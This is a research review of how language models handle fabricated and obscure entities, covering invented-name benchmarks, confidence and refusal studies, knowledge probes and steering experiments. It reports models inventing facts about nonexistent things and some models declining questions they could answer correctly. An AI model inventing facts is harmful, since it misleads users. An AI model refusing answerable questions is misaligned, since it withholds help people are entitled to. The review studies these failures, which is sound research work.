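*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) introduces a much larger set of about 62,400 invented names. Roughly 36,900 are technical terms, and the rest are entities such as festivals, elections and battles. To make a term, a program replaces half the words of a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, it turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by blending "enteric" and "macromolecule". To make an entity, it joins a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer word or phrase from the same category, such as "Wagner". The program then discards any name that occurs in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of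 text.

Jung and Gonen tested six small open models on the whole set. The share of responses that did not decline was 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B, 9.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested 15 other models on parts of the set. Larger models, reasoning models and models specialized in a field often declined less than smaller general ones.

The form of the question also mattered. On average, the six models failed to decline 16.2% of the time when asked whether a name existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. A model may therefore identify a name as nonexistent when asked directly, yet describe it when the question assumes it exists. In such cases the model has some information about whether the name is real but does not use it.

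Some of the responses that count as inventions may be reasonable. For example, one fabricated term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a model could sensibly explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by the drug. About 45% of the names come from a single source of medical terms, many of which may be open to similar interpretation. The set also has no category for people, even though some models are especially likely to decline questions about them.

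*Beyond Questions* used a smaller set of 100 nonexistent entities, including the "Gulf of Varennes" and the "iPhone 19 Pro". The prompt asked for everything the model knew about each one, as a list of separate facts, and told it to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. The last column is derived from the paper's other figures:

| Model | Entities described, of 100 | Facts invented | Facts per entity described |
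|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 1,944 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 617 | 7 |

Llama 4 Scout invented facts about the most entities, while DeepSeek V3.2 invented the most facts in total. A model's rank therefore depends on whether the test counts responses or individual claims.

Llama described 91 of 100 nonexistent entities, so it is unlikely to have declined to describe most real ones. It probably supplied few facts about real entities more because its lists were short than because it refused often.

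### Real but obscure entities

A model should always decline a question about a fabricated entity, but it should decline one about a real entity only if it can't answer correctly. GPT-3 correctly answered the question about Zijah Sokolović's birthplace, so declining would have been wrong.

A test with only fabricated entities can't detect whether a model also declines too often on real ones. Jung and Gonen found that models that declined often on nonexistent concepts also tended to decline relatively often on real ones. Llama 3.1 8B's low rate of invention may therefore come partly from a general reluctance to answer. To show that a model recognizes fabricated names, a test has to show that the model declines them much more often than real names it knows something about.

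Jung and Gonen conclude that nonexistent concepts can serve as a proxy for rare real ones, about which models are also prone to invent facts. Nonexistent concepts are useful for studying how readily a model makes things up, but they can't show whether it declines the right questions about rare concepts, because the model may know the answers to some of those questions.

*Beyond Questions* provides some evidence about real entities at different levels of popularity. It measures *precision*, the share of a model's stated facts that a set of reference documents supports, and *recall*, the share of facts in those documents that the model's list covers. The columns sort entities by their number of Wikidata statements:

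| Model | Measure | Under 20 | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 9% | 9% | 9% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 covered almost the same share of the reference facts at each level of obscurity. But as entities became more obscure, DeepSeek's precision fell while GPT-5.4's rose slightly. This is what one would expect if GPT-5.4 left out facts it was unsure of and DeepSeek guessed them.

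The rise in GPT-5.4's precision may be partly a measurement artifact. A true statement counts against precision if the reference documents don't mention it, and these documents probably leave out more about famous entities because much more has been written about them. In a check of 100 entities, the 20 web documents used per entity contained only 41% of the information in 200 documents. The same problem would lower DeepSeek's precision on famous entities, yet its precision was highest there, so the artifact doesn't easily explain the difference between the two models. The entities are also only moderately obscure, since each one needed a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least 10 Wikidata statements.

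How often a model answers can change even when its stored knowledge does not. At its lowest reasoning-effort setting, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 entities, compared with 15 at the highest. It also stated more facts in total at the highest setting, and recall rose from 17% to 31%. A larger share of those facts lacked support, so precision fell from 71% to 54%.

### People and cities

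The most direct evidence on how declining varies by type of entity comes from tests in Polish. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) uses 300 each of real athletes, writers, musicians and cities, sorted by page views on the Polish Wikipedia, along with 60 fabricated names of each type. The fabricated names follow the rules of Polish word formation and break into about as many tokens as the real ones, so length does not distinguish them.

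The largest model from each of four families answered questions of the form "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." about 320 of these entities, five times each. Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B had extensive training on Polish text, while Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B are general multilingual models. Only Gemma-4-12B declined, in 58% of its answers about real athletes, 64% about writers and 52% about musicians, but only 3% about cities.

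Such a large difference suggests that the model is cautious about people in general, regardless of what it knows about them. Questions about cities may also be easier to answer. "A town in Poland" is a safe description of a Polish city, whereas even a vague description of a person usually has to name an occupation. The refusal rates alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

Familiarity still made a difference when the entities were people. In an earlier set of 126 athletes, Gemma-4-12B declined 24% of questions about well-known athletes and 73% of questions about obscure or fabricated ones.

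Gemma was the one model that declined, but when it did answer a question about a real entity, it was never right for the least-viewed tenth and right only 25% of the time for the most-viewed tenth. Bielik-11B was the most accurate model in this small sample, with accuracy rising from 6% to 68% between the same two groups, but it didn't decline even where nearly all its answers were wrong.

A test that doesn't separate refusals from other answers can hide differences in accuracy. Brzezinka used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether each of these answers was factually correct, and Claude marked about 88% of Gemma's explicit refusals as correct. Gemma's accuracy therefore looked about the same at every level of popularity. The increase from 0% to 25% appeared only after Brzezinka removed the refusals.

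GPT-5.4 also seems especially cautious about people. In *Beyond Questions*, it returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 entities of any other type. The paper suggests this is deliberate, possibly as a result of safety training. People may also be harder to know about, since DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout had their lowest overall scores on people too. But GPT-5.4 may be declining questions about people where DeepSeek guesses, since GPT-5.4's precision on people was 69%, higher than for most other types, while DeepSeek's was only 29%, its lowest for any type.

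### Confidence and the decision to decline

If a model declines because it recognizes that it lacks a fact, its confidence in an answer should predict whether it declines. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this by converting 1,000 SimpleQA questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, to four-option multiple choice.

The models first had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen one. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option for declining. Measuring confidence in the first round ensured that the chance to decline could not affect it. The table shows the results as percentages of all questions, except for the last column, which is derived from the three before it:

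| Model | Right when forced to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 30.0 | 13.4 | 56.6 | 69% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 41.6 | 31.2 | 27.2 | 57% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 13.8 | 4.2 | 82.0 | 77% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 | 40.1 | 16.1 | 43.8 | 71% |

(The paper gives slightly higher accuracy on answered questions for Gemma and Qwen, 60.5% and 73.1%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

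The option to decline made every model's answers more accurate, but it also greatly reduced the number of right answers. GPT-4o's wrong answers fell by 23 percentage points, and its right answers fell by 34. DeepSeek's wrong answers fell by 28 points, and its right answers fell by 54. Both models declined many questions that they could answer correctly.

The prompt probably encouraged this. It told the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The results therefore show how models behave when invited to decline, which may differ from their default behavior. Even with this prompt, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of their analysis.

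For the four remaining models, lower confidence in the first round predicted more declining in the second. To estimate how much confidence a model needed before it would answer, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_C\,\text{confidence}+\beta_D\,\text{difficulty})}}$$

Difficulty here is the share of 20 attempts in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, so a higher value means an easier question. A model's natural threshold is the confidence at which the formula gives a 50% chance of declining. At average difficulty, this threshold was 38% for Gemma 3 27B, 74% for DeepSeek and 77% for GPT-4o. However, the paper's coefficients for a version of the formula that uses only confidence imply a threshold of 56% for GPT-4o. Gemma's low threshold is consistent with it declining least and giving the most wrong answers.

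These thresholds use corrected confidence. Before the analysis, the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities to match its accuracy on another 1,000 questions. DeepSeek was very overconfident, so its correction was especially large, and its 74% threshold corresponds to a much higher raw probability.

Confidence predicted declining far better than other properties of the questions did, such as their difficulty or how closely they matched the opening text of Wikipedia articles found by a search. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of either property. The match only roughly measures whether Wikipedia covers the topic, and the study did not sort questions by popularity, so it doesn't show whether obscure entities in particular lowered confidence and led models to decline. Confidence was also far from a complete explanation, since the regression with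 confidence alone had a pseudo-*R*² of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The models' stated confidence also improved predictions of which questions each of the four would decline. They gave this confidence as verbal grades for their first-round answers, and these grades separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the corrected probabilities did. A model's decision to decline may therefore reflect self-assessments that are poor guides to whether it is right.

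The researchers altered Gemma's internal activity to test whether its confidence affects how often it declines to answer. They compared its average activity on 25 questions with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, all answered correctly, and added the difference to its activity on 500 other questions. Gemma declined about 28% of questions without any change, 7.0% when they pushed it as far as possible toward high confidence, and 66.5% when they pushed it the other way.

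This shows that the altered activity affects how often the model declines, but it is weaker evidence that confidence in an answer does. The researchers ranked questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the direction they found may partly represent the choice to decline. The extra declining was also poorly targeted. Gemma got 53.7% of its answers right when it answered 93% of the questions, and only 59.2% when it answered one-third of them.

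The researchers also told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given percentage. A model with 80% confidence should answer until the required level reaches 80%. GPT-4o became as likely to decline as to answer at a required level of about 46%, and DeepSeek did at 76%. The original wording had little effect on Gemma, which declined under 5% of questions until the required level reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80% of questions when the required level was 100%.

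## Can a model's knowledge of an entity be predicted before it answers?

A model's internal activity as it processes a name predicts moderately well how many questions about the entity the model will answer correctly. This holds even for some models that never decline a question, so a model can register that a name is unfamiliar and still answer.

Researchers make these predictions with probes, small predictors trained on a model's internal activations. Training a probe doesn't change the model, whereas Kadavath and colleagues retrained their whole model to produce P(IK). If a probe works, the information was already in the model, although the model may not use it when it answers.

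### Hidden states and the last token of a name

A model represents each token of a prompt as a vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers. At first the vector depends only on the token and its position. Each layer of the model then adds two updates to it. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the *MLP* computes a further update at that position alone. The vector that results is a *hidden state*, so at each position:

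$$\text{new hidden state} = \text{previous hidden state} + \text{attention update} + \text{MLP update}$$

Attention only reaches backward, so the hidden state at the first token of a name can't reflect the rest of it. When GPT-2 processes "Napoleon" as N, ap and oleon, its hidden state at N is the same whatever follows, and only the state at oleon can reflect the whole name. Gottesman and Geva therefore read the hidden state at the last token of the name. They rely on earlier studies which found that models gather many of an entity's attributes there, and that a simple linear formula can often extract them. *LMEnt* cites much of the same research as evidence that models build their knowledge around entity names rather than individual tokens.

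### How KEEN works

KEEN, Gottesman and Geva's probe, is short for Knowledge Estimation of Entities. It predicts a model's accuracy on questions about an entity in four steps:

1. Run the model on the words "This document describes" followed by the entity's name, without generating any text. The opening words keep the name out of the first position, where hidden states can be distorted.
2. Record the hidden state at the last token of the name in three consecutive layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. In a model with 32 layers, these are layers 23, 24 and 25.
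3. Rescale each number in each layer so that the lowest value across a set of entities becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Then average the three rescaled vectors to get a single vector **z**.
4. Multiply each number in **z** by a learned weight, add up the results, and convert the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function σ.

The last step is

$$f(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{z}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{z}}}$$

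where **θ** holds the weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the squared difference between the score and the model's measured accuracy on questions about each entity.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hidden state has only three numbers. In one layer, the first number is −0.4 for Dante and ranges from −2 to 2 across all entities, so it becomes (−0.4 + 2)/4 = 0.4. If the other two layers give 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.5. With weights of 2, 1 and −4, the predictions might be:

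| Entity | **z** | Weighted sum | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante | 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 4 of 5 | 0.0025 |
| Sokolović | 0.3, 0.2, 0.7 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 1 of 5 | 0.0065 |

Once trained, KEEN needs one pass through the model for each new entity. Gottesman and Geva estimate that asking the model questions about the entity instead would take 5 to 27 times as long. Someone would also need to know the right answers to check the model's responses.

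### KEEN's accuracy

The researchers took 3,472 entities from PopQA and extended its 16 relations to 42, which gave an average of 5.3 questions per entity. They trained the probe on 2,223 of the entities, used 555 to choose settings, and tested it on the remaining 694. The table shows how well three predictors correlated with accuracy on the test entities:

| Model | Page views | Last layer's attention update | KEEN |
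|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The gap between KEEN and page views is probably smaller than it looks. These correlations measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and raw page views fit a line badly because a few famous entities have vastly more views than the rest. Mallen and colleagues used the logarithm of page views for this reason. In a footnote, Gottesman and Geva say that KEEN still did better on questions for every model when they used a version of log page views, but they don't give those correlations. In a second test, Vicuna 13B wrote biographies and KEEN predicted the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Switching to the logarithm raised the correlation for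 page views in that test from 0.37 to 0.65, close to KEEN's 0.66.

A correlation of about 0.6 also understates how well KEEN works, because measured accuracy is noisy. If a model would get half of all possible questions about an entity right, its score on five random ones would have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Even a perfect estimate of the model's knowledge would therefore correlate with measured accuracy at well below 1.

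KEEN tended to overestimate accuracy for the entities a model answered least accurately about, and underestimate it for those it answered most accurately about. This is common when a predictor minimizes squared error from imperfect information, because predictions near the average reduce the expected error. The raw score is therefore too high for the entities where a warning matters most.

To see what the probe relies on, Gottesman and Geva converted the hidden states into scores for every token in the vocabulary and trained a version of KEEN on those scores. For Pythia 12B, the tokens that raised the predicted accuracy included "Senator", "Players" and "nationality". Those that lowered it were mostly fragments, numbers and abbreviations, such as "imi", "16" and "AMPK". The researchers suggest that a hidden state promotes such fragments when the model has little information about the entity.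 A version using only the 50 most influential tokens still had correlations of 0.48 to 0.64.

The predictor may rely partly on the type of entity rather than on the model's familiarity with the particular one. PopQA's questions about football clubs differ from its questions about songs, and some questions are easier than others. For example, Pythia 12B's accuracy was 0.60 to 0.75 for football clubs that scored high on "Players", compared with an average of 0.35 for all entities. The study doesn't include a predictor that uses only the entity's type, which would show how much this matters.

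### Knowledge that a model no longer expresses

Gottesman and Geva also tested whether KEEN's score changes when a model learns something. They further trained 20 copies of Llama 2 7B, each on Wikipedia paragraphs about a different entity, and applied the probe they had trained beforehand. On average, accuracy on questions about the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score rose by 0.18. The score therefore doesn't depend only on fixed properties of a name, such as its spelling. However, the paragraphs both taught the model facts and repeated the name, so the test doesn't distinguish knowledge from familiarity.

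The extra training also made the models less accurate about other entities, but KEEN's scores for those entities hardly changed. To find out why, the researchers selected 85 entities on which one retrained model had become less accurate although their KEEN scores had not dropped. Their average accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while their average KEEN score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49.

They then used *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one place in a model to another. They copied the hidden states for the entity's name from layers 20 to 23 into the next-to-last layer, bypassing the layers between. Accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level on average. The information was still in the middle layers, but the retrained later layers had kept it out of the answers.

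The full recovery is partly due to generous scoring. The researchers counted a question as answered if patching from any of the four layers produced the right answer, so the patched model had four attempts. For an entity called "Recovery", accuracy was 0.17 originally, 0 after retraining and 0.50 after patching. An increase above the original accuracy is hard to explain if patching only restored lost knowledge.

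KEEN's score is thus closer to a measure of the facts a model has stored than of those it will recall. Calderon and colleagues found that recent models fail to recall many stored facts about less popular subjects, so a probe of the middle layers could overestimate a model's accuracy on those subjects.

### Predicting the answer to a single question

KEEN gives each entity one score, so it can predict that about 55% of a model's claims about Napoleon will be right, but not whether the model knows which military academy he attended. Predicting that requires a probe that also takes the question into account.

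Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model answered. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and separately for those it answered wrongly. The direction from the wrong average to the right one is **w** = **μ**<sub>true</sub> − **μ**<sub>false</sub>. A new question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint **μ** of the two averages:

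$$\text{score}(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then **w** is (3, 4), with length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question with the hidden state (4.5, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 0 × 4)/5 = 1.2, which puts it on the side of right answers. A question with the hidden state (1.5, −1) scores −2.2, which puts it on the side of wrong answers.

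The researchers found this direction for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA, then tested it on other kinds of question. They compared it with the models' stated confidence and with *assessors*, classifiers that use only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. On new trivia questions, the best assessor did slightly better than the probe. On other factual questions, the probe's AUROC was higher than the best alternative's, by 0.05 to 0.18 for which country a city is in, 0.10 to 0.22 for the birth years of notable people, and 0.04 to 0.15 for Olympic medals.

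The results for cities and birth years are especially relevant to obscure entities because each set repeats one question with different names, as in "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" Only the name changes, so any useful ranking of the questions has to depend on the entity. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not compare the scores with popularity, so their results don't show how much of the ranking could have come from page views.

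The signal is simple enough that 160 example questions gave a robust direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, however, the direction learned from trivia did little better than chance, as did the assessors and stated confidence. The direction therefore seems to reflect recall of facts rather than a general expectation of success.

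### Predicting knowledge without running the model

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces PEEK, a method that doesn't need them. A separate *embedding model* converts a statement such as "Garifuna is a population of Guatemala" into a vector, and a linear layer predicts from that vector whether a given language model knows the fact. Training this layer requires testing the language model on a sample of facts, but predicting its knowledge of other facts doesn't require running it.

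In the main test, a model counted as knowing a true statement if it answered yes when asked whether the statement was true, or no when asked whether it was false. On facts from DBP100k, a database derived from Wikipedia, PEEK's best prediction was right about 91% of the time for GPT-4o mini, compared with a baseline of 67% for always guessing the more common outcome. For GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 92% and 83%. Results were weaker on a second database, YAGO310, where the best prediction for GPT-4o without step-by-step reasoning was right 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of 51%.

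Every statement in this test was true, so a model that simply accepted plausible statements would count as knowing them. PEEK could then succeed by predicting which facts sound plausible. Sharma and colleagues also tested the method on claims from biographies that models had written themselves, and its accuracy reached 86%.

PEEK is better suited to finding gaps in a model's knowledge than to screening questions before a model answers them, because the statement it evaluates already contains the answer. It was tested on new facts from the same databases it was trained on. The assessors in *No Answer Needed*, which also used external embeddings, did well on new trivia questions but much worse on other subjects. PEEK might lose accuracy in the same way.

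### Separating real names from fabricated ones

The models that Gottesman and Geva tested date from 2023 or earlier. In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Brzezinka tested twelve newer models on the Polish names described earlier, 1,200 real and 240 fabricated. The real names of each type fall into ten equal groups by page views.

Brzezinka's main probe reads the hidden state at the end of a question such as "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." It is a logistic regression, trained to tell the three most-viewed groups from fabricated names, and its output is the probability that an entity is real. The table gives results for the largest model in each family:

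| Model | AUROC, real vs. fabricated | Rank correlation with page views | Accuracy on the most-viewed tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.93 | 0.57 | 68% |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.90 | 0.28 | 43% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 0.09 | 25% of answers given |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.11 | 16% |

In all four models, the probe separated real names from fabricated ones. Token counts can't explain this, because Brzezinka matched them between the two groups. Spelling may explain part of it, since a classifier that used only short letter sequences reached an AUROC of 0.79. The hidden states added about 0.15 to that for Bielik-11B but only 0.07 for Qwen3-14B.

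The models' answers were much less informative. Brzezinka also measured *semantic entropy*, which is high when several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. It separated real from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.75 for Bielik-11B, 0.59 for PLLuM-12B and 0.48 for the other two models, which is about chance. Qwen3-14B's answers about invented people were roughly as consistent as its answers about real ones, even though its hidden states distinguished them.

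The signal also mostly transferred between languages. Brzezinka tested four Bielik and two Gemma models with the same Polish names but the question in English. A probe trained in one language and applied to new names in the other kept 98–100% of its AUROC for the Bielik models but only 74–93% for the Gemma models. Asking in English did not improve the signal in Gemma, so its weaker results with Polish names probably don't come from difficulty with Polish questions.

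### Tracking how well known an entity is

Familiarity scores clearly rose with popularity only for the models with extensive Polish training, the Bielik and PLLuM families. The average correlation between these scores and page views ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 across the seven models in these families, and was at most 0.11 across the five Gemma and Qwen models.

Model size mattered less. The correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.57 between the smallest and largest Bielik models, but only from 0.08 to 0.11 as Qwen3 grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

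PLLuM's developers took existing models and continued their pretraining on Polish text. The correlation between the familiarity score and popularity rose from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo to 0.28 in PLLuM-12B, which builds on it, and from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM version of that model. The architecture and size stayed the same in each pair, so this is good evidence that exposure to Polish text makes the score more sensitive to popularity, though PLLuM's separate post-training may also have contributed.

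A model with a flat score may still register differences in familiarity. Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B gave mostly wrong answers even about the most-viewed tenth of entities, so nearly all of these names may be obscure to them. Page views on the Polish Wikipedia may also be a poor measure of how often a name occurred in the models' training text. Brzezinka took the views from a recent twelve-month period, after the models' training had ended, and some entities in the lowest group had no views.

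An earlier pilot used 336 real entities, half well known and half obscure, and found an average correlation of 0.75 across six models. Because of this choice of entities, a score that only separated the two halves would reach the same figure, as with Mozafari and colleagues' two extreme groups. Brzezinka reports that a correlation remained among the well-known entities alone, but the later design with ten groups is a much stricter test.

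In Bielik-11B, the familiarity score and accuracy rose together across the ten groups. The score also helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type, so it contains some information about the model's knowledge that public popularity does not. Qwen3-14B gave a similar result, but its figures are less reliable because it answered most questions correctly for only 7 of the 240 real entities tested.

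### Deciding whether to answer

A familiarity score is available before the model writes anything, so a program could use it to send questions about unfamiliar entities to a search engine, much as Mallen and colleagues did with page views. Methods that compare sampled answers require the model to generate those answers first.

Brzezinka compared these approaches by the *area under the risk–coverage curve*, where lower is better. To calculate it, one ranks the answers from most to least trusted, finds the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averages these rates. In the first section's example, the rates were 0%, 50%, 33% and 50%, so the area is 0.33. A perfect ranking of the same four answers would give 0.21.

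The table gives results for the three models that never declined, on 320 entities each:

| Method | Work required | Bielik-11B | PLLuM-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no ranking | None | 0.841 | 0.922 | 0.978 |
| Uncertainty about the answer's first token | One pass | 0.722 | 0.886 | 0.985 |
| Familiarity probe | One pass | 0.701 | 0.852 | 0.923 |
| Semantic entropy | Five answers, grouped by another model | 0.697 | 0.811 | 0.944 |

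The probe used far less computation than semantic entropy and did about as well for Bielik-11B, worse for PLLuM-12B and better for Qwen3-14B. For Bielik-11B, a perfect ranking would have an area of about 0.55, because the model was mostly right about only 51 of the 320 entities. Both methods therefore achieved roughly half of the possible improvement.

These figures probably favor the probe. Brzezinka trained it to detect fabricated names, and the error rates imply that 80 of the 320 entities are fabricated and that every answer about those is wrong. Among real entities alone, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers better than the probe did for Bielik-11B (AUROC 0.81 versus 0.76) and PLLuM-12B (0.78 versus 0.72), though neither difference was statistically clear.

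In the preprint, the probe scores much worse than semantic entropy when averaged over all four models, at 0.708 against 0.797. Nearly all of that gap comes from Gemma-4-12B, whose refusals mostly counted as correct. Gemma refused mainly when the entity was unfamiliar, so low familiarity scores often went with answers marked correct. Without Gemma, the probe averages 0.825 and semantic entropy 0.817. When Brzezinka removed Gemma's refusals, no method ranked its remaining answers usefully.

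It is unclear whether the probe is more useful than looking up an entity's page views. The preprint claims that the probe did better for Bielik-11B, with an area of 0.662 compared with 0.606 for page views. But a lower area is better, so these figures favor page views, and elsewhere the preprint reports 0.701 for the same probe, not 0.662. Even if page views rank these entities as well as the probe does, the probe can score any name, while page views are available only for entities that a program can identify and find on Wikipedia.

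## How does recognition of an entity lead to an answer or a refusal?

Researchers have found signals inside several models that mark an entity as known or unknown. Adjusting these signals can make a model decline a question it would normally answer, or invent facts about a person who doesn't exist. These experiments show that information about familiarity can change what a model does, while probes show only that the model contains it. It is less clear how much a model relies on these signals when nobody adjusts them.

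### Splitting a hidden state into directions

A single number in a hidden state rarely corresponds to anything recognizable. Properties such as "this is a city" seem to correspond to *directions*, which are particular combinations of the numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each hidden state **x** as a sum of a few of them:

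$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j a_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here **d**<sub>j</sub> is a direction, *a*<sub>j</sub> is how active it is, and **b** is a constant vector. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reproduce hidden states accurately while using as few active directions as possible, so nearly all the activities are zero for any one hidden state. After training, researchers work out what each direction represents from the text on which it is active.

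Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the constant vector is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could represent the state (3.8, 2.4) as 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8), with (0, 1) inactive.

*Steering* adds a multiple of one direction to the hidden state while the model is running:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

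Adding (0.6, 0.8) with a strength α of 5 changes the example state to (6.8, 6.4). The later layers then continue from the altered state. If the model's answer changes consistently, the direction can influence the answer.

### Directions for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to two sizes of Google's open Gemma 2 models and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata and had each model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.

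The researchers acknowledge that these labels are rough, because a model can guess some attributes correctly or fail to recall the ones tested. The labels also depend on recall of facts rather than familiarity, so an entity counts as unknown if its name appeared often in the model's training data but the model can't recall any of the tested facts. A direction that separates known from unknown entities could therefore represent familiarity with the name, access to facts, or both.

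The researchers read the hidden state at the last token of each name. They scored each direction by taking the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracting the share of unknown entities on which it was active. A direction active on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown players scores 0.75. To find directions for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction.

They wanted directions that worked for entities in general, so they ranked each direction by its lowest score across the four types. In this invented example, they would choose direction B:

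| Direction | Players | Films | Songs | Cities | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the 26-layer, 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then leveled off. The directions that worked across all four types also appeared in the middle layers, while those in earlier layers were more specialized and less accurate. Early layers probably do worse because attention has not yet combined the parts of the name at its last token.

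The chosen "known" direction was active on names such as "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" direction was active on altered versions such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Each altered title is made of ordinary words, so the unknown direction depends on the combination of words and not just on rare tokens.

The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training text ended:

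| Model | Known direction active | Unknown direction active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The unknown direction was active far more often in every model, but in the Gemma models it was inactive for almost half of the new songs. Some of those songs may share titles with older ones.

A simpler explanation is that both directions track how predictable a name is, which Abdallah and colleagues used as a measure of familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues argue against this because, across ordinary web text, each direction's activity on a token had a correlation of less than 0.07 with that token's probability. But a direction that is active on very few tokens will have a low correlation even if those tokens are unusually predictable. In Gemma 2 2B, the known direction was active on 0.6% of tokens and had a correlation of 0.067. If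 we treat the direction as simply on or off, these figures imply that the tokens it was active on were, on average, almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. Predictability may therefore explain part of the known direction, but it explains less of the unknown direction, which had a correlation of zero in the same model.

### Steering a model toward refusal

To test whether the directions affect behavior, the researchers asked the chat versions of the models 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

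Without steering, Gemma 2 2B declined some questions about every type of entity. When the researchers added the unknown direction at the end of the name and at the markers that close the user's message, the model declined almost all the questions. Adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly. For example, with the unknown direction added, the model declined to give LeBron James's birthplace, which it normally gets right. It normally declined to say when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, but with the known direction added, it said he was a baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

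The added steering vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the altered state consisted mostly of the added direction. Ordinary text may never put the model in such a state. The effect was also uneven across strengths. Without steering, the model answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player it knew nothing about, was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 to 400 it declined to answer, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 700 it asked for the correct spelling of his name.

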